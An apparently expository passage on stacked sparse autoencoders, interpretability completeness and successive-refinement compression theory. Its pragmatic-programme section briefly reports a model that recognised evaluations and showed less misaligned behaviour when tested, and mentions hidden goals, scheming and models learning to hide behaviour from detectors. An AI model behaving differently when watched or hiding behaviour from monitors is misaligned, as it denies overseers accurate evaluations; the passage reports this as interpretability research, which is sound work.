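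*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good reconstruction can be misleading. The paper tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 entries, each activation a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. By a rough calculation, the best 20 of 3,200 random directions, with their strengths fitted jointly, would also explain about two thirds of the variance of a random vector with 100 entries, so the other three designs reconstructed the activations about as well as random directions would.

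Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with baseline SAEs whose directions or encoder weights they held at or near random values, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They report that the baselines had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for ordinary SAEs, and an auto-interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90. A high score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own directions. The rest of each baseline was still trained on real activations, so these results don't measure how much of pure noise an SAE would explain.

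Even a residual of zero doesn't show which directions the model uses. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of one direction $v$. A stage can reproduce these activations with two directions that each lie 80 degrees from $v$, on opposite sides, because their sideways parts cancel. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero error on data along a single line, and that the active directions of one can be almost perpendicular to those of another.

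### Three things a leftover could be

A residual that no longer beats its noise baseline may still contain structure in a form that the stages can't express and errors that the earlier stages made, as well as noise in the model's computation.

True noise is the least likely to explain much of the residual, because activations are a fixed function of the weights and the text. The closest thing to noise is rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for language models, rounding changes a number by at most 0.4%, so rounding an activation once adds a squared error of at most about 0.0015% of its squared length. These errors build up over many layers, but they would have to grow enormously to explain a residual of several per cent. A more plausible candidate is variation that follows from the weights but has no description much shorter than the network itself, which would be noise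 to anyone trying to understand the model. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that SAE error appears to level off above zero as SAEs get wider. Engels and colleagues report that Gao's group suspected activations have dense components, perhaps resembling Gaussian noise.

Structure in another form could be dense, like the spread-out component in the analysis by Ma and colleagues, or curved. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, and a stage has eight directions, one for every three hours, and uses one at a time. On average it leaves 5% of the squared length. The leftover for 00:45 is a small vector perpendicular to the midnight direction. The leftover for 11:15 is perpendicular to the noon direction and is exactly the same vector. A latent in the next stage would be active at both times, and its description would make little sense, even though the model is storing only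 the time.

Errors from the earlier stages can be more misleading because they may be readable. The sparsity penalty makes every active latent slightly too weak, so the residual contains a faint copy of each. Mallat notes a related fault in matching pursuit, where subtracting a new direction puts back components along directions chosen earlier.

The dictionary can also have the wrong directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy in an idealised SAE. Under these conditions, if "labrador" is never active without "dog", and the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to absorb part of the "labrador" direction, however different the two directions are. Suppose the model represents a poodle as $(1, 0)$ and a labrador as $(1, 1)$, and the "dog" latent points along $(1,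 0.5)$. Its best reconstruction of the poodle is $(0.8, 0.4)$, which leaves a residual of $(0.2, -0.4)$. This residual contains a negative amount of "labrador" that was never in the activation. A second stage could learn a latent for "dog, but not a labrador", and we might wrongly conclude that the model represents that concept.

One way to find such errors is to retrain the first stage from a different random start, or to refit the strengths of all the active latents together. Structure in the activation should survive these changes better than the stage's own mistakes. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do, which suggests that much of the residual doesn't depend on the particular training run. But a bias common to all SAEs would produce the same pattern.

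### Noise to one dictionary, order to another

Optimists reply that a residual is noise only relative to a dictionary. Mallat compares this to hearing a crowd speak a foreign language, which we perceive as background noise although it is full of information. The stopping test can likewise misclassify simple signals as noise. If the dictionary consists of the coordinate axes, the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ has a best correlation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is below the noise threshold. The test would reject it at once, although it is easy to describe. A pure tone fails for the same reason, but a dictionary of tones can represent it with a single direction.

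Changing dictionaries can therefore reveal structure in what looked like noise. Mallat describes how Berger, Coifman and Goldberg restored an old recording of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Their method searches a large collection of bases for the one that best suits the recording and extracts everything above the noise threshold. It then searches for a new basis that suits the remainder, and stops when the best basis has nothing above the threshold. Boosted SAEs are similar in that they learn a new dictionary at each stage.

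Features that are well suited to SAEs can also end up in the residual. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can leave a feature out if the feature varies widely enough while each existing latent is off. A feature may also be missed because it is rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made some artificial features much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The missed features were ordinary directions, each active on few inputs. SAEs are designed to find such features, so a later stage might find them.

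I think this defeats the simplest version of the pessimistic argument, in which failing to fit one dictionary means failing to fit them all.

In the stronger version of the argument, the problem is the form of the stages, because each new SAE has new directions but still outputs a sparse sum of fixed directions. The spread-out component in the analysis by Ma and colleagues varies equally in all of its 900 dimensions, so rotating the dictionary within them does not reduce the error. If most of the residual is like that, further SAEs will keep reducing the error only about as fast as they would on noise.

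The noise baseline could distinguish between the two views. The test would compare the next stage with an identical SAE trained on matching Gaussian noise, measuring the share of variance that each removes from its own held-out samples. Optimists should expect the stage trained on the residual to remove a clearly larger share until very little is left, while pessimists should expect that lead to disappear when the residual is still large or still matters to the model's predictions.

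A lasting lead would show that the residual has structure, but not that people can understand it. The leftovers from the time-of-day circle would easily beat noise, but their latents would still not distinguish 00:45 from 11:15. The test of the latents' descriptions therefore also needs a baseline, such as descriptions of latents from an SAE with random directions. If the lead disappeared, the next step would be to fit a different kind of model to the same residual, since a residual that no SAE can distinguish from noise may still have a simple description in another form.

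## The case for changing the kind of explanation, or stopping short of completeness

If the next SAE removes no more of the residual than it would of matching noise, training another SAE after it makes little sense. Researchers could instead fit a different kind of model to the residual, or leave it unexplained, because a partial explanation may be good enough for its purpose.

The argument for a different kind of explanation is that a residual persisting across stages is evidence against the form they all share, a sparse sum of fixed directions. However, researchers who can pick any form after seeing the residual can always fit it, if necessary by using a copy of the network. A new form therefore needs its own restriction. Existing proposals use different restrictions, and only some have any kind of completeness built in.

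### A dense channel beside the SAE

The smallest change is to keep the SAE $g$ and add a linear map $B$, making the explanation $\hat a = g(a) + Ba$. The map is the same for every token and has no sparsity constraint. Engels and colleagues fitted such maps to existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and on held-out text the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the SAEs' errors. The completeness of this explanation has to be measured, because the outputs of the SAE and the map need not sum to the activation.

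In the simplified model by Ma and colleagues, a sparse stage recovers a cue but misses a component spread over 900 directions. A linear map could pass that whole component through unchanged. The residual would almost vanish, but the explanation of the component would just be a copy of its 900 numbers.

Limiting the rank of $B$ prevents this. A map of rank 90 can pass on only 90 independent combinations of the activation's entries, so it would recover at most a tenth of the spread-out component. A low-rank channel is therefore a good explanation only if the dense part of the activation occupies few dimensions.

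The order of training also matters. If the SAE and an unrestricted map $B$ train together, the best solution is for $B to be the identity and the SAE to return zero, which leaves no error but explains nothing. Engels and colleagues avoided this by training the SAE first, then fitting $B$ to its error.

### Transcoders with a linear path

Copying the input no longer works if the explanation has to predict what a part of the network does. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it predicts the output of a network component from that component's input. The component is usually an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path to the transcoder and call the result a skip transcoder. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

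$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The linear path partly makes up for a limitation of sparsity. While the same 32 latents stay active, the sparse part of the transcoder is a linear map of rank at most 32, plus a constant. A real MLP may act on the same inputs as a linear map of much higher rank, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ can supply some of the missing rank.

Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They tested both on Gemma 2 2B with 131,072 latents, 32 of them active per token. Replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's raised the model's prediction loss by 1.60%, compared with 0.53% for the skip transcoder's. The skip transcoder's latents were also easier to describe, with an auto-interpretability score of 79.6%, against 75.8% for the SAE's.

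The better descriptions seem to come mainly from predicting the MLP's output from its input, and the lower loss from the linear path. In Pythia 160M, a smaller model, a transcoder without the linear path raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE's 1.10%, and adding the path reduced the increase to 0.73%. The auto-interpretability score rose from 70.2% for the SAE to 78.7% for the transcoder without the linear path, and adding the path raised it only to 80.9%.

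A skip transcoder's completeness still has to be measured, and the scores don't measure how well people understand $W_{\text{skip}}$. The auto-interpretability score covers only the latents, so it doesn't directly penalise moving computation from the latents to the linear path. A single linear map is much easier to analyse than an MLP, but $W_{\text{skip}}$ has about 5.3 million entries in Gemma 2 2B, and Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

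### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition explains the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) writes the weights as a sum of components, each a full set of weights for the network. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input, and pushes each one to be simple, spanning few layers and few directions. Because every component is as large as the network, the method takes a lot of compute, and the paper tests it only on three toy models.

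Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use much smaller parts. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a sum of rank-one matrices $u_cv_c^\top$, each reading one direction of its input and writing to one direction of its output. A small trained function estimates how important each part is on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises both high importance and any change in the network's output. A part can therefore have an importance of 0 only if the network works equally well with that part on, off or anywhere in between. In toy models that squeeze up to 40 features into 10 dimensions, the parts matched the true weight directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within about 3% of the true values.

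Both methods use a loss to push the sum of the parts towards the original weights, so a small gap can remain. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give this gap a component of its own,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_cv_c^\top,$$

which makes the sum exact. Completeness is thus built in for the weights, but only in the sense in which an SAE's output plus its residual always equals the activation. What matters is whether the network needs $\Delta$, so training keeps it small and requires the network to work with $\Delta$ at any strength.

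The 2026 paper applies the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposes 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, with an average of 205 active per token. With $\Delta$ removed and every part switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the active parts switched on, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The full set of parts is therefore nearly complete for behaviour, but the short list a person would read for each token is much less complete.

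A harder test lets an optimiser choose the strengths of the supposedly unimportant parts to do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero if the altered model predicts the same probabilities as the original. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160. They argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but the choice of test can greatly change how long an explanation must be. To explain why the model closes an angle bracket, they found 14 parts that gave the right prediction when the other parts were set to their estimated importance, but failed completely when an optimiser chose the other parts' strengths. For a slightly shorter prompt, the set they found using the harder test had 162 parts.

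This method may also have a natural stopping point, which a stack of SAEs lacks. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count is stricter than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders used nearly all their latents at every size. Splitting one part into many specialised ones doesn't help here, because the network must still work when the inactive ones are switched back on. The decomposition also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders at equal sparsity when each method used its standard training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched.

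### Training a model that leaves less to explain

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) change the network itself. They train small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

To explain how a model does a task, they search for the smallest circuit that can do it, freezing everything else at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

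A circuit of this kind has no reconstruction error, because it consists of the model's own weights. Its behavioural completeness is measured one task at a time, by how well the model still performs the task after the freezing. This does not measure how well people understand the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated pipeline found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affect the loss, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models. Most of the important weights therefore still lack a readable description, even in models designed for interpretability.

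The bigger limitation is that sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues, who made the estimate, don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. To explain an existing model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In two test cases, changing a readable node in the sparse model and translating the change shifted the ordinary model's predictions as expected. But each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so using the method to explain an ordinary model reintroduces reconstruction error.

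### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, describes its move from aiming for complete reverse engineering to working on problems that bear directly on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The team thinks each project should have a "North Star", meaning a worthwhile step towards safe AGI, and a proxy task that tests progress towards that step. One such task is to find a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model.

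The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this without a complete account of the activations. Nanda takes this as evidence that simple methods can work better than complex ones.

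The team also criticizes its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress mainly by how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and it now asks, "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

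Simple methods also did better at making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, in a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. A direction computed from differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the use of an SAE may not explain the whole gap.

This criticism applies to stacks. If an eighth SAE reduces FVU from 5% to 4%, a pragmatist will ask what researchers can now do that they couldn't do with seven.

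### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, first author of the paper on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues, among other things, that a model's outward behaviour often can't settle which of several hypotheses about it is right, such as whether it is scheming (hiding its real aims). He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger.

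Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. A safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works. In a small example from the weight-sparse models, one circuit judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, which implies that a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

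Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks good feedback. He proposes replacing a model's activations with the values that written descriptions predict, then checking whether the model still performs well. This would suit a stack well because it tests both behaviour and human understanding, whereas loss recovered and the auto-interpretability score each cover only one. However, Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests devised so far. He sees this as room for progress and points out that circuits have become far simpler since 2022. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the simpler circuits come from models trained to be interpretable.

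### Whether completeness is reachable, and whether it is worth the cost

The two programmes disagree less than their titles suggest about whether completeness is reachable. The DeepMind team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has been disappointed by progress on ambitious work, but it doesn't rule out success with more time. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

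A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that a capable model contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for one question at a time isn't enough, because a fully reliable answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it. In a stack, that structure could be in the residual. Researchers could settle for well-supported answers, but the commenter then sees little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic programmes.

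The programmes disagree more about whether completeness is worth pursuing. The DeepMind team thinks more researchers should work on problems where they can measure their impact soon. Another commenter on Gao's post replies that pragmatic tools have limited potential, because if developers use a tool to detect bad behaviour and then optimise against what it detects, they encourage models to hide that behaviour from the tool. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. This commenter would call a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects AGI much sooner could accept all of this and still choose the pragmatic programme.

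Critics also question whether proxy tasks are a reliable guide. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review that broadly supports the pragmatic programme, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher, claiming that measurable interventions will crowd out understanding and that researchers must choose between the two. The Sonnet audit is some evidence against such a strict choice, since the researchers had to know what the direction represented before they could learn anything from subtracting it.

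Experiments on stacked SAEs can help settle whether completeness is reachable, but not whether it is worth the effort, which depends partly on what a researcher wants to know. Even a large residual may do little harm if the aim is to detect or change one known property, because researchers can test the result directly. Any residual is a much more serious problem for someone who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden goal, because evidence of that goal could be in the unexplained part, however low the FVU is.

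## What compression theory says about coding in stages

Compressing a signal in stages is a simpler version of the same problem. The aim is to achieve a small squared error with as few bits as possible, and nobody has to understand the code. Information theorists have worked out fairly precisely how many extra bits staging requires under these conditions. Their results help to distinguish two reasons why a stack's progress might slow. Coding in stages could be inefficient in itself, or the data could take many bits to describe by any method.

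### Rate and distortion

The rate of a code is the number of bits it spends per sample, where a sample is one number from the source. Its distortion is the average error it leaves, here the squared error. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, trace the theory that connects the two to Shannon's work in 1948. Its central object is the rate-distortion function, the lowest rate at which any code can achieve a distortion of $D$:

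$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\,d(X,\hat X)\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

Here $X$ is the sample, $\hat X$ is its reconstruction, $d$ measures the error between them, and the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that $X$ and $\hat X$ carry about each other. The minimum is taken over all mappings from $X$ to $\hat X$, including random ones, that keep the average error at or below $D$. A code that handles many independent samples together can get arbitrarily close to $R(D)$, and no code that meets the same error limit can go below it.

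For a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest distortion at a rate of $R$ bits is

$$D(R) = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}.$$

Each additional bit per sample cuts the squared error to a quarter, so three bits leave 1/64 of the variance. If $J$ stages split $R$ bits equally, each stage multiplies the error by $2^{-2R/J}$, and together they multiply it by $2^{-2R}$, the same factor as a single $R$-bit code. Three one-bit stages can therefore do as well as a single three-bit code.

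This holds only for long blocks of samples. The best one-bit code for a single Gaussian number records its sign, which leaves 36% of the variance instead of 25%.

### When stages cost nothing

In *Successive Refinement of Information*, Equitz and Cover (1991) asked when a description can be optimal wherever it is interrupted. They call a source successively refinable if a staged code can reach each distortion $D$ along the way using a total of only $R(D)$ bits per sample, the minimum rate for that distortion.

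The best code for a single Gaussian number can't always be built in stages. If the number has variance 1, the best two-bit code divides the line at 0 and ±0.98, and the best three-bit code divides it at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. The three-bit code has no cuts at ±0.98, so it can't be made by adding a bit to the two-bit code.

With long blocks, the answer depends on the source. Let $\hat X_1$ be an optimal coarse description and $\hat X_2$ an optimal fine one. Equitz and Cover prove that staging is free if and only if the two can form a Markov chain with the source,

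$$X \to \hat X_2 \to \hat X_1, \qquad\text{meaning}\qquad p(\hat x_1,\hat x_2\mid x) = p(\hat x_2\mid x)\,p(\hat x_1\mid \hat x_2).$$

This means that someone who has the fine description learns nothing more about the source from the coarse one. The coarse description then contains only information that the fine one must include anyway, so none of its bits are wasted.

Gaussian sources with squared error satisfy the condition. The coarse description has variance $\sigma^2 - D_1$. Adding an independent Gaussian correction of variance $D_1 - D_2$ gives the fine description, and adding independent noise of variance $D_2$ to that gives the source. The correction plays the same role as a stage fitted to a residual. Coding in stages also reduces the search. For blocks of 20 samples, a one-step code at two bits per sample requires searching $2^{40}$ codewords, about a trillion, while two stages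 at one bit per sample require searching $2^{20}$ each, about two million in total.

*Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures* (Chow and Berger, 1997) shows that the condition fails for a source that is a mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance and means $-\mu$ and $\mu$.

An example by Equitz and Cover shows how a failure can happen. Their source takes the values 1, 2 and 3, with 2 much rarer than the others, and the error is the absolute difference. For some pairs of distortion levels, the best coarse description uses all three values, while the best fine description uses only 1 and 3. The two-valued description can't carry everything that the three-valued one reveals about the source, so the coarse stage uses bits on information that the best fine description would leave out.

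Activations may well fail the condition too. A feature that is present on some tokens and absent on others produces two clusters, which resemble the mixture more than a single Gaussian.

### How much staging can cost

Even when coding in stages takes extra bits, the excess is limited. If a staged code has used $R_i$ bits per sample by stage $i$ and reached distortion $D_i$, its rate loss is $R_i - R(D_i)$. *All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) proves that for independent samples from any source, with squared error, some staged code keeps the loss at or below half a bit per sample at every stage. If the first stage must be optimal by itself, the loss at the second is at most one bit. For two stages, *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes* (Feng and Effros, 2003) lowers these limits to 0.38 and 0.725 bits.

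The limit of 0.725 is more relevant to a stack of SAEs, because the first SAE trains without regard to later stages. The loss matters less at very low distortion, where every source is at least almost successively refinable, according to *Incremental Refinements and Multiple Descriptions with Feedback* (2020).

These bounds are reassuring for audio at several bits per sample but not for SAEs, which work at very low rates. Suppose an SAE uses 50 of its 16,384 latents on a token. Identifying those 50 takes about 490 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 400. For an activation with 2,304 entries, that is about 0.4 bits per entry. If we loosely treat each entry as a sample, staging could waste as many bits as the whole first stage uses without violating the theorems. The theorems rule out a severe penalty at high rates, but a stack of SAEs could still need many more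 bits than the best single description.

The general bounds also assume more powerful stages than a stack has. They let the fine reconstruction depend on all the earlier codes in any way, whereas the stages of RVQ and boosted SAEs can only add their outputs together. *Additive Successive Refinement* (Tuncel and Rose, 2003) studies this restriction and finds that it requires no extra bits for Gaussian sources with squared error. For a binary source, however, additive refinement requires extra bits at every distortion, while general refinement requires none.

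For a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1, the best reconstructions are 0.2 and 0.8 at a squared error of 0.16, and 0.1 and 0.9 at 0.09. Moving from the coarse code to the fine one requires a correction of $-0.1$ or $+0.7$ after 0.2, but $+0.1$ or $-0.7$ after 0.8. An additive code uses the same list of corrections in both cases, so it must include all four, although only two are useful at any time. Feng and Effros give separate bounds for additive codes, but one is useful mainly at low rates and the other depends on the entropy of the source.

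How we measure error can also matter, since plain squared error may not reflect what a model's later layers use. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026) prove in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries stays successively refinable, meaning that coding it in stages causes no loss, even if we multiply the error by any fixed matrix before squaring it.

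Coding in stages can be less efficient when each component has its own error limit. Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues analyse pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers in *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria* and find losses of up to 0.161 bits per pair. The loss can reach 0.5 bits if the first stage serves only one number and the second stage only the other. A stack could face a similar problem if its early stages concentrated on the largest parts of an activation while the model's behaviour depended on smaller ones.

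### Why returns diminish even when staging is free

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If we rotate a Gaussian vector so that its components are independent, with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, the best way to divide the bits among them is reverse water-filling. We choose a water level $\mu$ and give component $i$ an error of

$$D_i = \min(\mu, \lambda_i), \qquad\text{which costs}\qquad \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{D_i}\ \text{bits}.$$

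A component with variance above the water level gets just enough bits to bring its error down to $\mu$. The others get no bits, and the code reconstructs each one as its own average.

More bits lower the water level, and this never takes bits away from a component that already has some. A code can therefore lower the level in stages. Babaoglu and colleagues show that the costs add up exactly, because

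$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{D_i^{(1)}} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{D_i^{(1)}}{D_i^{(2)}} = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{D_i^{(2)}},$$

where the superscripts number the stages. Any slowdown in such a code must come from the data, since staging costs nothing.

Suppose the variances fall as a power law, $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, which is a common rough model for high-dimensional data. When the code has reached component $k$, the water level is $k^{-a}$. The $k$ coded components each have this error, and the uncoded ones keep their full variance. As long as $k$ is large but much smaller than $d$, the total distortion and the total number of bits are about

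$$D \approx k\cdot k^{-a} + \int_k^\infty x^{-a}\,dx = \frac{a}{a-1}\,k^{1-a}, \qquad R \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac a2\log_2\frac ki \approx 0.72\,a\,k.$$

The number of bits grows in proportion to $k$, so distortion falls as a power of the rate $R$, namely $R^{-(a-1)}$. Cutting the distortion by a factor of ten takes ten times as many bits if $a = 2$ and a hundred times as many if $a = 1.5$.

Once every component is above the water level, the behaviour changes. If $R_d$ and $D_d$ are the bits and distortion at that point,

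$$D = D_d\, 2^{-2(R-R_d)/d},$$

so the error now falls exponentially, though slowly, because all $d$ components share each new bit.

Take $a = 2$ and $d = 2{,}304$, the size of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, and let each stage bring in another 100 components, which costs about 140 bits. The results are:

| Stage | Components coded | Variance unexplained | Share of the remainder that the stage removes |
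|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.19% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 0.58% | 51% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.38% | 35% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.28% | 27% |
| 8 | 800 | 0.13% | 15% |

The second stage removes about half of the variance that is left, the third about a third, and the fourth about a quarter. The share keeps falling until the code reaches the last component, after about 3,300 bits, when 0.03% of the variance is left. From then on, every 140 bits remove 8% of what remains.

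Each of the later stages is optimal, and the whole stack is as good as any single code of the same length, although an observer who saw only the first eight stages might conclude that the later ones were failing. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the stages have run out of structure they can express. It is also weak evidence for fast convergence. This source satisfies the weak-learning condition, but the minimum share is only 8% and would be smaller in a space with more dimensions.

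The calculation assumes Gaussian data, and real activations have structure that a good code could exploit. But that structure could also take more bits to describe at later stages, so there is no reason to expect constant shares from a real stack either. Comparing the stack with an expanded SAE of the same size is fairer, because both encode the same data.

### Multistage quantization in practice

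Juang and Gray introduced multistage vector quantization for speech coding in 1982, mainly because a single large codebook takes too much memory. Four codebooks with 256 entries each store 1,024 vectors, but adding one vector from each can produce over four billion different outputs. A single codebook would have to store all of them.

Engineers found that the gains shrank after the first few stages. One reason is that vector quantization works well when the entries of a vector depend on each other. The first codebook captures the strongest of these dependencies, such as the overall shape of a speech spectrum. The entries of the residual are closer to independent, so coding them together in later stages helps less.

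Another reason is that earlier stages can divide the data in ways that later stages can't use. Salehifar, Nanjundaswamy and Rose (2018), in *On Quantizer Design to Exploit Common Information in Layered Coding*, give the example of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 6. The best four-level code cuts the range at 1.5, 3 and 4.5, while the best six-level code cuts it at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They share only the cut at 3, so a six-level code that has to keep the cuts at 1.5 and 4.5 will have a larger error than the best one.

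Each later codebook also has to encode different kinds of residuals. Suppose the first stage sorts vectors into two groups, one with residuals $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the other with residuals $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A second codebook with two entries could reproduce either group exactly. If both groups must share it, the best choice is a pair such as $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, which resemble none of the residuals and leave half of their squared length as error.

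Standard layered codecs for audio and video have this problem because they code the base layer's error with a scaled copy of the base layer's quantizer. Salehifar and colleagues describe a method that chooses the second quantizer based on the interval the first one selected. This method performs better than the standard one but still worse than a code without layers.

*Residual Quantization with Implicit Neural Codebooks* (2024) extends this idea to many stages with a method called QINCo. In theory, every combination of earlier codes should have its own codebook. With four stages of 256 entries, this would require over four billion vectors, so QINCo trains a neural network to generate them when needed. The network takes the reconstruction so far and an entry from an ordinary codebook, and returns an adjusted entry. Training can start from an ordinary RVQ, and a follow-up paper, *Qinco2* (2025),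 notes that a suitable network design then guarantees an error no worse than the RVQ's.

Audio compression has developed in the same way. SoundStream, the 2021 codec whose RVQ loop matches the recursion for staged explanations, uses a neural network to turn sound into vectors before quantizing them. At 6,000 bits per second, it has 80 bits for each vector. A single codebook would need $2^{80}$ entries, but eight codebooks need only 1,024 each. Replacing them with 80 one-bit codebooks lowers the quality only modestly, so even a long chain of weak stages can work well. *QINCODEC* (2025) criticises ordinary RVQ for using fixed codebooks regardless of how earlier stages shape the error, and adopts QINCo's generated codebooks for audio.

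A stack of SAEs has the same limitation as ordinary RVQ. The second SAE's encoder can respond to different kinds of residual, but its dictionary is the same whatever the first SAE's codes are. Adding latents to the second SAE can help, for example by giving each group in the example above its own directions. A dictionary that changed with the earlier codes could be smaller or more accurate. But it could easily make the explanation harder to read, because a latent would no longer have one direction, and a single description of it might not hold from one token to the next.

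Joint training is another way to improve a staged code. Babaoglu and colleagues compress the weights of language models as sums of codebook entries, and they train all the codebooks together. Early codebooks can therefore adapt to later ones, unlike the early SAEs in a boosted stack. The training objective also rewards a good reconstruction from the first codebook alone, from the first two, and so on, so that users can drop later codebooks to save memory. The resulting models predict text better than those from earlier methods that offer several levels of precision.

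### What it costs to code noise

In all of these systems, a codeword doesn't have to mean anything. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda, 2012) is an extreme example, because its dictionary is made entirely of random numbers. The dictionary's columns are divided into $L$ sections, one for each stage. Each stage picks the column in its section that best matches the residual and subtracts it with a strength fixed in advance. This is very close to matching pursuit, except that matching pursuit searches the same dictionary at every stage and calculates each strength from the residual.

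The paper measures rate in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. At a total rate of $R$ nats per sample, each stage multiplies the squared residual by about $1 - 2R/L$, so after all $L$ stages the distortion is

$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{2R}{L}\Big)^L \approx \sigma^2 e^{-2R}.$$

This is the Gaussian limit $D(R)$ again, written in nats. A long stack of random dictionaries therefore codes Gaussian noise as efficiently as any method can, provided the blocks are long enough. In simulations with blocks of a few hundred samples, the code left 12% of the variance unexplained at 1.8 bits per sample, compared with a theoretical minimum of 8%.

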